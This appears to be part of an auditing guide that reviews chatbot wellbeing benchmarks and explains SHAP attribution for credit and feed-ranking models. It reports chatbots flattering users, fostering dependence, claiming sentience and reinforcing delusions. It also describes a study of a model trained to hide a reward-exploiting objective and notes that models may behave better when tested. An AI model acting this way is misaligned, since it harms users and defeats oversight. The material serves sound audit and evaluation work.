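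The same signs can have other causes. A model may flatter because it learned from human writing that is full of politeness, or because an app's operator added hidden instructions to be warm. Training on ratings can produce flattery even if the company has never measured retention. An auditor who finds these signs has evidence of the model's behaviour, but needs the instructions to raters, the training rewards and the tests used to choose which version to launch before drawing any conclusion about the objective.

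Makers of evaluation sets have sometimes inferred developers' aims from how their models behave. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) concludes from replies alone that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". *Can AI Be Humane?*, Building Humane Technology's event page for its test set HumaneBench, takes weak scores on respecting users' attention as a sign that companies train models to maximise engagement. That may be true, but neither set includes evidence about how anyone trained a model.

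### What the published sets found

The table below gives the main results and their dates. DarkBench tests for "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people against their own intentions, and user retention is one of its six categories. ImpactBench comes from MIT Media Lab's undated page *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which covers newer models than DarkBench or HumaneBench.

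| Set and date of scores | Material | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench, March 2025 | 660 single prompts, 14 models | Three language models | User retention in 77% of cases, from 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 97% (Llama 3 70B) |
| HumaneBench, late 2025 | 800 scenarios, 14 models | Three language models | 71% of models turned harmful under adversarial instructions and 3 models held firm |
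| EUDAIMONIA, September 2026 | 969 opening messages with 3,147 checks, 26 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Violations in 13.8% of checks for Grok-4.7, 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| ImpactBench, undated | 48,540 simulated conversations, 10 models | A language model | Models avoided soliciting further engagement in 1.7% of the relevant tests |

These percentages are not directly comparable. DarkBench's retention prompts ask for friendship outright. One describes a terrible day and says the writer "could really use a friend right now". Any warm answer risks counting as an attempt to foster friendship, so the 77% mostly measures how readily the models offered friendship when asked. The models are also old, so the scores are now of historical interest.

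HumaneBench's headline result comes from tests in which models were told to ignore human interests. It measures how easily an operator could turn a model against its users, which matters for a companion app built on another company's model. The baseline condition is more relevant to an ordinary chatbot, and every model scored above 0.5 in it on a scale from −1 to 1. The main weakness was in how models treated users' attention. According to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*, models encouraged users to keep chatting after hours of conversation instead of suggesting a break.

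Press accounts give different totals for HumaneBench. ForkLog and *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) both report 15 models, four of which held firm, and ForkLog puts the share that turned harmful at 67%. Ten failures is 71% of 14 models and 67% of 15, so the makers probably added one model that passed, most likely GPT-5.1. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, mentions some manual scoring in addition to the three judge models.

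EUDAIMONIA shows how quickly such scores can change. Grok-3 had the highest violation rate, 67.3%, and 19 months later Grok-4.7 had the lowest. The Claude Opus models' rates barely changed between February and September 2026, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60%. Neither better general ability nor longer reasoning before answering guaranteed a better score. Claude Opus 4.6 violated 30.8% of checks without extended reasoning and between 30.9% and 31.6% with it.

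An auditor asked about engagement should not rely on the overall rate, because it includes checks such as whether a chatbot says "we" as if it were human. Averaged over all 26 models, the rate was 63% for posing as a replacement for human relationships and 54% for flattery. The overall rate can also improve while one behavior gets worse. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better overall than its predecessor, but when users seemed to treat it as a person, it failed to make clear that it is an AI more often, by 16.3 percentage points.

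### Drawing scenarios from real use

Auditors who invent test messages tend to leave out ones that only users would think to send. Kran and colleagues wrote examples by hand and had language models produce more in the same style. Huang and colleagues instead started from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access to ChatGPT.

Reading millions of messages with a strong model would have cost too much, so a small model discarded most of them, a better one narrowed the rest, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the final selection. This reduced about 1.4 million English prompts to 1,047 casual messages to which ChatGPT had given a reply that broke the design code. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 322.

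An evaluation set built only from ChatGPT's failures would be unfair to ChatGPT, so Huang and colleagues had three models from different companies answer each message and added a check for every requirement that any of the models violated. They also had language models rewrite other real messages to make violations more likely, and kept 647 rewrites that stayed close to the originals in topic and tone.

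Huang and colleagues tested whether the rewrites were realistic by showing seven annotators pairs of messages and asking which was real. For rewrites that had passed an automated naturalness filter, the annotators chose correctly only 29% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so a figure this low suggests that the annotators noticed a difference and took the rewrites for the real messages. Huang and colleagues instead conclude that people could not tell the two apart. The choice between real and rewritten messages matters little for comparing models, since the models' violation rates on the two correlated at 0.92.

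Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already made some model fail, so Grok-4.7's 13.8% is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves with the public. To estimate that, an auditor needs a random sample of recent conversations from the company's logs. WildChat also excludes conversations that its makers identified as coming from minors, so it is a poor source for an audit about teenagers.

### Writing the scoring rule and checking the judge

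A scoring rule should let two people working independently reach the same verdict from the same transcript. DarkBench tests whether a chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, which leaves a lot to the rater's judgment. A narrower rule might be: "After the user says they are leaving, does the reply ask a new question, offer new content or express regret?" The rule should also list exceptions, such as when a user is in danger, and state whether it applies to a single reply or a whole conversation.

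The auditor then has people label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The simplest comparison is the share of replies on which judge and people agree, but this can flatter a poor judge when failures are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In DarkBench, where sycophancy appeared in only 13% of cases, the Gemini judge agreed with the human annotators on that category 89% of the time. Its kappa was just 0.27, because two judges who nearly always said "no" would agree about 85% of the time by chance. GPT-4o's kappa for sycophancy was 0.73. On user retention, the three judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.72.

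False alarms do the most damage when true failures are rare. Suppose 5% of replies really fail, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the good replies. It will report a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%, nearly double the truth, and more than half its flags will be wrong. An auditor who has measured both error rates against human labels can undo this:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

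Here that gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 5%. The correction depends on accurate human labels, which are often unreliable. MIT Media Lab had outside experts review 18 of ImpactBench's behaviours. Their majority verdict matched the judge in 83.3% of cases, but the experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 across behaviours, where 1 is perfect agreement. When experts disagree that much, the auditor should rewrite the rule before looking for a better judge.

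A judge may also favour its maker's products. Kran and colleagues found that the Gemini judge scored Gemini's replies as showing less brand bias than the other two judges did. Huang and colleagues used a Claude model to judge a set of models that included Claude, so they repeated the scoring with judges from OpenAI and Google. The ranking hardly changed. This supports the ranking, but all three judges could still be scoring too strictly or too leniently.

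### Long conversations on the public interface

Some failures appear only after several turns. In one ImpactBench conversation, a model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told them to turn it down when they pressed for an answer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so much more often in longer conversations. Such claims may prolong conversations, or may just be more likely to appear in long ones.

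Testers have two main ways to produce a long conversation. They can replay a real one, giving the model the transcript up to a certain point and scoring what it writes next. Huang and colleagues did this with 229 conversations, but the users in them were responding to ChatGPT rather than to the model under test. Testers can also have a second language model play the user and respond to the tested model's own replies, but this simulated user may behave unlike any real person. MIT Media Lab limits the variation between runs by specifying which points its simulated user raises and at which turns.

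The interface used for testing also matters. Most researchers test models through an API, which lets developers send messages to a model directly from their own software. The public uses an app, which may add hidden instructions, filters and memory. The Princeton-led study *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API and the app for the models behind ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.

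The test used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic or psychotic ideas, and pseudoscience. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with a "seeker" personality for 20 turns. Running each opening on both models through both routes gave 56 conversations. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT's website by hand. Two people graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and referring the user to outside help.

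ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. ChatGPT-5 was slightly worse on the website than through the API, so an auditor cannot test through the API and apply the same correction to every model. The gap is more surprising because OpenAI said in its documentation that it provided these API versions so developers could evaluate the models used in the app.

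On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5, but ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per turn. The two models referred users to help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. A single average per conversation would not have shown this difference, which matters because a user whose delusion is deepening needs the referral late.

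Fourteen conversations per combination is a small sample, and the two graders' turn-by-turn scores had a correlation of only 0.41. The main findings held whichever grader's scores the researchers used, including an automated judge's. They ran the conversations in temporary chats, which switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, so the study can't show how memory affects the chatbot's responses. An auditor of a companion app would want to test with memory on and over several days, because that is how people use such apps.

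### How many conversations an auditor needs

An auditor who runs 300 independent conversations and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. For a chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures daily.

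Comparing two models takes more. Suppose one fails in 5% of conversations and the other in 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs this many conversations for each model:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

Both calculations assume that the conversations are independent. Turns within a conversation are not independent of each other, and neither are repeated runs of the same scenario. If the 300 conversations were ten runs each of 30 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, they would give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 81 independent conversations. The upper bound would then be nearly 4%. Adding new scenarios usually helps more than repeating old ones.

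A large benchmark can contain little data on any one behaviour. ImpactBench has 48,540 conversations, but they cover 809 behaviours, with six scenarios per behaviour for each of ten models. Its 1.7% pass rate for not soliciting further engagement therefore means that one conversation in 60 passed. This is good evidence that these models, as a group, commonly solicit engagement under pressure, but six conversations per model are too few to distinguish a bad model from a slightly worse one.

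The same caution applies to age. Half the scenarios have a teenage user and half an adult, a matched design like the paired prompts auditors use to test for discrimination. Models gave emotional support without encouraging dependence 20 percentage points less often with teenagers than with adults. If this difference also comes from a single behaviour, it amounts to six conversations out of 30. That would justify a larger test, especially for a product popular with teenagers.

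### Holding back part of the set and testing again

Once a set is public, a developer can train on it, deliberately or by accident. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept the 229 longer conversations secret. Four of the models they tested came out in September, and two of these, Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, had the lowest violation rates on both the published messages and the secret conversations. The recent gains are therefore unlikely to come only from training on the published messages.

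The secret part changed some rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 came fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more often there. A held-back set can reveal such differences only while it stays secret, so an auditor who tests a model on a company's servers should assume the company can see the questions. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they would with the public.

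An audit also goes out of date when the company updates the model. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for the ChatGPT-5 API with an earlier benchmark's August results on the same 14 openings. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed. ChatGPT-4o's API results stayed about the same, so a difference in method between the two rounds probably doesn't explain the change.

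It took a repeated test to reveal that the deployed model had changed, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that testing models for safety is "practically for naught" if a company can change what it deploys the next day. An auditor can run a small fixed evaluation set every week to detect changes, and repeat the full audit when the results change. The set and the judge have to stay the same, or the auditor will not know whether the chatbot or the test has changed.

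### Whether auditors can find a planted objective

Auditors rarely learn whether they were right, because nobody knows for certain what a commercial model's training has taught it. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a known objective and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

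Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. Only one team lacked that access, so its failure could also be due to skill or luck. Still, the result fits the point that a company's objective is hard to infer from its chatbot's replies. The successful teams also relied on training data that few companies would give an outside auditor.

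The AuditBench models that Sheshadri and colleagues built in 2026 include some with a behaviour closer to what this audit examines. These "emotional bond" models steer conversations to make users emotionally attached to the assistant.

Planted behaviours need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model barely shows its planted behaviour.

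### What happens to the people

A benchmark violation is a warning sign, and Huang and colleagues say they do not claim that a single bad reply harms anyone. Evidence about harm has to come from following people over time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and questioned 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

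Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and later use. There was an indirect association, because people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who used them intensively at the end reported lower wellbeing. Through this pathway, each standard deviation of initial intensity was associated with wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower. For companionship and confiding, the figure was 0.02. These effects are very small, though an average can hide a large effect on a few people.

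The researchers also tested whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. Each additional standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation less of that time was in turn associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.02 between intensity of use and wellbeing.

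Surveys like this cannot establish the direction of cause and effect. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who fell ill or lost a job during the year might see friends less, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot did no harm or helped a little. Adjusting for wellbeing at the start accounts for people who were already unhappy, but not for those whose lives got worse between the surveys. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out, and those who stayed may differ from them.

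Random assignment solves the first problem. Anderson and colleagues cite two sets of experiments that used it. In one, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off afterwards. In the other, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering models made users less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the model. The second result is directly relevant to an audit because the experiments varied the flattery itself. However, they measured intentions and dependence, not how people fare over a year.

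The company is best placed to run the missing experiment. It could give a random half of its users a version without follow-up hooks and unprompted flattery, then survey both halves some months later on their wellbeing and time with other people. If the true effect were as small as the −0.03 in the Character.AI study, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 17,400 people in each half. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but a popular chatbot has more users than that every day.

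## Using SHAP to see which inputs drive a model

A loan model may use dozens of inputs. An auditor who finds that it scores one group lower than another will want to know which inputs produce the gap, and the most common tool for this is SHAP. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP uses the rule to divide the difference between one person's score and the average score among the model's inputs.

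### The Shapley formula

The contribution of input i to one person's score is

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and S stands for each set of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S have this person's values and the others are unknown. The second bracket is the change in that average when the auditor also reveals input i.

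The first bracket is a weight. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it (0! is 1). If the auditor revealed the inputs one at a time in random order, the weight would be the probability that exactly the inputs in S came before i. So φᵢ is the average change from revealing input i, over every possible order.

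Suppose a bank's model uses only income and postcode, and its average score is 0.50. For one applicant, the score is 0.60 with only income known, 0.35 with only postcode known, and 0.40 with both.

| Order of revealing | Effect of income | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Postcode first | 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +0.075 | −0.175 |

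The two SHAP values sum to −0.10, which is this applicant's score minus the average score. The effect of income depends on the order in which the inputs are added, because they interact. This applicant's income adds less to the score when it comes after the postcode.

The number of sets doubles with every extra input. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (2026) describes a system with 19 inputs, which gives 524,288 sets for each item it explains. Averaging each set over the system's 100 comparison items would take about 52 million runs of the model, so the system uses 24 random orders of the inputs instead. Sampling adds random error, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with new orders to see how much the values change. SHAP values also depend on the comparison group. A refused applicant's values will be different if they are measured against all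 applicants rather than only approved ones.

### Splitting the gap between two groups

Each person's score equals the average score plus that person's SHAP values. The mean score of a group is therefore the same average plus the group's mean SHAP value for each input. When the auditor subtracts one group's mean from the other's, the average score cancels:

gap in mean scores = sum over all inputs of (mean SHAP value in group 1 − mean SHAP value in group 2)

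This works only if the auditor uses the same comparison sample for both groups. Suppose a bank scores equal numbers of majority and minority applicants from 0 to 100. Majority applicants average 62 and minority applicants 50, a gap of 12 points, and the overall average is 56.

| Input | Majority mean | Minority mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Postcode | +4 | −4 | 8 |
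| Time in current job | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Existing debts | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Total | +6 | −6 | 12 |

Postcode accounts for 8 of the 12 points, and debts offset 2. This gives the auditor a place to start. The 8 points may still be justified, because postcode may carry real information about repayment. The auditor also can't use these figures to predict what would happen if the bank dropped postcode and retrained the model, since other inputs could partly replace it.

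*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, simulates 10,000 borrowers, with men and women equally likely to default. When the tutorial's code under-reports women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier, and the SHAP decomposition correctly attributes the gap to reported income. But it would also do so if women really earned less, so an auditor needs outside evidence, such as payroll records, to tell a data error from a real difference.

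Errors in the outcomes used to train the model are harder to find. In another simulation, the data omit some of the women's defaults, and the model's inputs include a shopping score correlated with sex. The decomposition attributes the resulting gap to the shopping score, even though the score is measured correctly. Adding an error in women's job histories that works in the opposite direction makes the overall gap disappear, but the decomposition still reveals both errors. An auditor should therefore split the gap by input even when the total is close to zero.

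The tutorial separates these two errors by retraining the model with sex as an input. The part of the gap due to missing defaults moves from the shopping score to sex, and the part due to job history stays where it was. With real borrowers, the sex input would also absorb any true difference in default rates, so the result would be harder to interpret.

The decomposition also explains only the output the auditor chooses to analyze. The tutorial decomposes a gap in log-odds, a transformed probability of default. If the complaint is about refusals, the auditor should run SHAP on the approve-or-refuse decision, because a small gap in scores near the cut-off can produce a large gap in approvals.

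### Breaking or keeping correlations among inputs

The formula doesn't specify how to handle an unknown input. When only income is known, the model still needs a postcode to produce a score. In interventional (or marginal) SHAP, the auditor takes postcodes from random applicants, which breaks the correlation between the two inputs. In conditional (or observational) SHAP, the auditor takes postcodes only from applicants with the same income, which keeps the correlation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, explain that the two versions are sure to agree only if the inputs are independent.

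An extreme case shows how far they can differ. A model's only input is X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its score equals X. A protected attribute A, which is not an input, also always equals X. The table gives the average score for a person with X = 1.

| What is known | Correlations broken | Correlations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.5 | 1 |
| X only | 1 | 1 |
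| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of A** | **0** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of X** | **0.5** | **0.25** |

The difference arises in the second row. If the auditor fills in X from random people, knowing A changes nothing. If the auditor fills in X from people with A = 1, they all have X = 1, so the score is certain.

To find out whether the model itself uses an input, an auditor should break the correlations. This version of SHAP correctly gives A a value of zero. It also suits an applicant who wants to know what to change. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found in a loan experiment that it was the better guide to changing the model's prediction. If the auditor wants to know whether the scores carry information about a protected group, it is better to keep the correlations and add the protected attribute to the list of inputs, even though the model ignores it.

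Researchers disagree about whether an input that the model never reads should get any credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses nearly the same example to argue that conditional values are misleading. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that such credit can help expose redlining, in which a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. The disagreement largely goes away once the auditor decides which question to answer. An auditor would be wrong to take the 0.25 as proof that the bank looks at ethnicity, or the 0 as proof that its model has no proxy. Neither number replaces a formal test of proxy use, because A would get the same 0.25 if X were a legitimate predictor of repayment.

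Both versions have practical drawbacks. Breaking correlations makes the model score people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that many of these invented cases lie well outside the data the model learned from, so the model's scores for them may be arbitrary. Keeping correlations requires the auditor to estimate how the inputs in every combination vary together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds marginal values, which break correlations, much simpler to estimate.

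An auditor with the resources should report both. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines them by splitting each input's value into a part due to the model's use of that input and a part due to correlations. In the example, A would get 0 for use and +0.25 for correlation, and X would get 0.5 for use and −0.25 for correlation.

### SHAP on a ranking model

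A feed's ranking rule has far fewer inputs than a credit model if the auditor starts at its last step, the weighted sum of predictions. Suppose the rule is

score = 1 × predicted minutes watched + 10 × probability of a reply + 2 × probability that the user would report being satisfied

For a plain weighted sum, the SHAP value of each signal with correlations broken is simply its weight times its distance from the average.

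| Signal | This video | Average video | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.08 | 0.03 | +0.5 |
| Probability of satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.6 |
| Score | 2.9 | 2.5 | +0.4 |

The video scores above average even though the platform predicts that the user is half as likely as usual to be satisfied with it. The auditor can check this by changing one signal at a time and rerunning the ranking. Raising predicted satisfaction to 0.60 should lift the score to 3.5. If it doesn't, the rule contains something else, such as a cap on one signal. The auditor should also record whether the video's position changes, because a filter applied after the ranking may cancel the effect.

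Auditors can learn more by varying a model's scoring rule than by varying its input signals. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's published 2023 algorithm and simulated how posts spread under different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sites, and sometimes increased it. A threshold that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce it. The problem was that the original rule adds its signals together, so many predicted likes can make up for a lack of replies. A list of SHAP values would not have revealed this. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, which is debatable given the evidence that people often reply to things they object to.

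Published code is rarely enough for SHAP analysis. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the feed backwards through about 615,000 lines of code that X had released and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that figure in production. The release also contained code that the feed no longer uses. According to Li and Gao, X published some ranking weights in August 2026 and cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0. To attribute a real post's score to its inputs, an auditor would still need the platform's predictions for that post and the settings in force at the time.

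Running SHAP on the last step also doesn't explain the predictions that step uses. In X's 2023 system, those predictions came from a neural network with several thousand inputs. If an auditor finds that predicted watch time moved a sad video up the feed, they have to run SHAP again on the watch-time model to learn whether, say, the user's late-night viewing raised the prediction.

SHAP can show that a ranking rule gives watch time more weight than satisfaction, but not that the feed harms anyone, because the calculation includes no measurement of how users fared. The satisfaction input is itself the platform's prediction of how a user would answer a survey.

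Input attribution is much less useful for a long chatbot conversation. If the auditor treats each message as one input, a conversation of 40 messages has about a trillion possible subsets, and treating each word as an input gives far more. Sampling reduces the work, but deleting messages leaves conversations that make no sense. The chatbot's earlier replies are also part of its input, and they would have been different if the user had never sent the deleted message. SHAP also explains a single number, such as the probability of the next word, but whether a reply is meant to keep the user talking depends on the whole reply. An auditor learns more by replaying the conversation with one message changed and scoring the new replies.

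### Two studies of discrimination that used SHAP

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, audited models they had trained on a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. They left gender out of the models and tried 12 configurations. They used two types of model, logistic regression and XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees), and three ways of correcting for the small number of defaults. They tested each combination with and without inputs such as age and marital status.

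All 12 models passed the usual fairness checks. The ratio of favourable outcomes between men and women was close to 1, and the difference measures were close to 0. But when Navya and colleagues trained further models to predict gender from the remaining inputs, the best reached an AUC of 0.65, meaning it would rank a random man and a random woman correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstract credits this result to "purely non-sensitive and financial features", but the results section reports that the configurations with age and marital status did better than those with financial inputs alone.

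In the SHAP analysis, the most recent repayment status mattered most when the models used only financial inputs, with a share of between 0.13 and 0.29 of the total in the four configurations reported. When the models also had demographic inputs, marital status reached 0.195. Navya and colleagues also compared SHAP values between men and women and found the largest difference for age, with a T-statistic of −6.98. They conclude that the models rely on different signals for men and women, and that hidden discrimination persists despite the standard checks.

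The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. A model without gender as an input gives the same score to a man and a woman with otherwise identical records, and the same SHAP values if the comparison sample is the same. Mean SHAP values can still differ if, for example, the women in the data are younger. A T-statistic also grows with sample size. If the test covered all 30,000 records in two equal groups, a T-statistic of −6.98 would correspond to a difference of only about 0.08 standard deviations.

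The AUC shows that the data contain some information about gender, but not that the default models used it to treat women worse, and the outcome measures showed almost no difference in treatment. The models were also weak. They were right 76% to 78% of the time, and always predicting repayment would have been right about 75% of the time, since about a quarter of the customers defaulted. Splitting the small gap in treatment by input, as in the 12-point example, would have been a better test for biases that cancel out.

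*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, FAccT 2022) examines what happens when a developer removes a protected attribute from biased training data. In its example, loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore postcode. A model trained on those decisions without race learns to use postcode instead, with a weight equal to the correlation between postcode and race. At a correlation of 0.6, improving the postcode by one unit lowers the interest rate by 0.6 units. The paper calls this induced discrimination.

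Their remedy is to train the model with race as an input and then remove race's influence. The model scores each applicant as a member of each racial group, and the final score is the average of these, weighted by each group's share of the population. Postcode has the same influence on this average as it had in the full model, which in this example is none.

They tested this with logistic regression on simulated data and on three public datasets, covering reoffending, German credit applicants and US census incomes. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest, repeating this 30 times for the first two and 10 times for the census data. To worsen the racial bias in the reoffending data, they removed 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended. In the simulation with biased decisions, SHAP showed that dropping the protected attribute made a correlated input more influential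 as the correlation rose, while averaging kept its influence steady. On the real datasets, most competing methods left smaller gaps between groups than averaging did, but they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of inputs correlated with it.

An auditor can turn this into a test by training one model with the protected attribute and one without, then comparing postcode's SHAP values in the two. The test uses the model with the attribute as its standard, so it would miss discrimination by clerks who had already redlined by postcode. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting any unfairly affected inputs first.

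### How far to trust the numbers

A positive SHAP value for an input doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the score. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, with an average score of 0.50. The score peaks at 0.70 for an income of €50,000 and falls steadily to 0.60 at €70,000. An applicant earning €60,000 scores 0.65, so the SHAP value of income is +0.15, but a pay rise would lower the score. Another model with the same average and the same score for this applicant would give the same SHAP value, even if its score rose with income at €60,000.

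Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their result covers SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. The contributions it assigns to the inputs must add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output, and when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's contribution must depend only on its own function. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when one input changes slightly. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP was close to random guessing on nearly every task.

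The theorem assumes a flexible class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods recover linear models correctly, so a bank with a simple weighted scorecard is not affected. The theorem also concerns predictions about the effect of changing an input, whereas the group-gap decomposition is exact arithmetic that doesn't depend on such predictions. An auditor who wants to know the effect of changing an input can change it and rerun the model. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how sharply the model can respond. An auditor needs only one extra run to see how a different postcode would affect one applicant's result.

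A model can clearly depend on an input even if that input's SHAP value is zero for every realistic case. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed such a model in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. This is possible because the version of SHAP that breaks correlations between inputs also uses the model's scores for unrealistic cases, and these can cancel the input's real effect. The researchers proved that an auditor can fix this by shuffling each column of the data independently and calculating SHAP values on the shuffled data. If the average size of an input's SHAP values is then close to zero, the input has little effect on the model.

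Results can also depend on choices that look technical. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that an input such as age can rank higher or lower depending on whether it is recorded in years or in bands. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods whose rankings for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5. They want studies to report choices such as which comparison sample was used and how absent inputs were handled.

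Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal, in *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models Using Explainability Methods*, tested SHAP on a model with known coefficients that predicted health-insurance claims from three inputs. SHAP got the order and size of the inputs' contributions wrong, and occasionally the sign. Some of this may come from comparing different quantities, since a coefficient measures the effect of a change and SHAP measures distance from an average. It is still sensible for an auditor to first test the software on a simple model with known answers.

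Explanations supplied by the audited company can mislead, so the auditor should compute its own on the deployed model rather than check the company's from outside. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that, for several explanation methods other than SHAP, checking from outside can take an impractical number of queries. It recommends giving third-party auditors more access to the model. To confirm that it has been given the deployed model, the auditor can rescore a sample of recent applications and compare the results with the decisions that applicants received.

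### Access needed and secrets at risk

Basic SHAP needs only black-box access, but the auditor must be able to set every input, see the score as well as the decision, and run the model many thousands of times, none of which a bank's public application form allows.

| Computation | Access needed | What the output could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with correlations broken | Queries with chosen inputs, and a comparison sample of applicants | The inputs and their approximate influence |
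| Splitting a group gap | The same, plus each applicant's group | Average influence of each input, and the gap itself |
| SHAP with correlations kept | The same, plus enough records to estimate how inputs go together | Patterns in the customer data |
| Shuffled-column check | Queries with unrealistic inputs, and applicant records | Whether the model uses an input |
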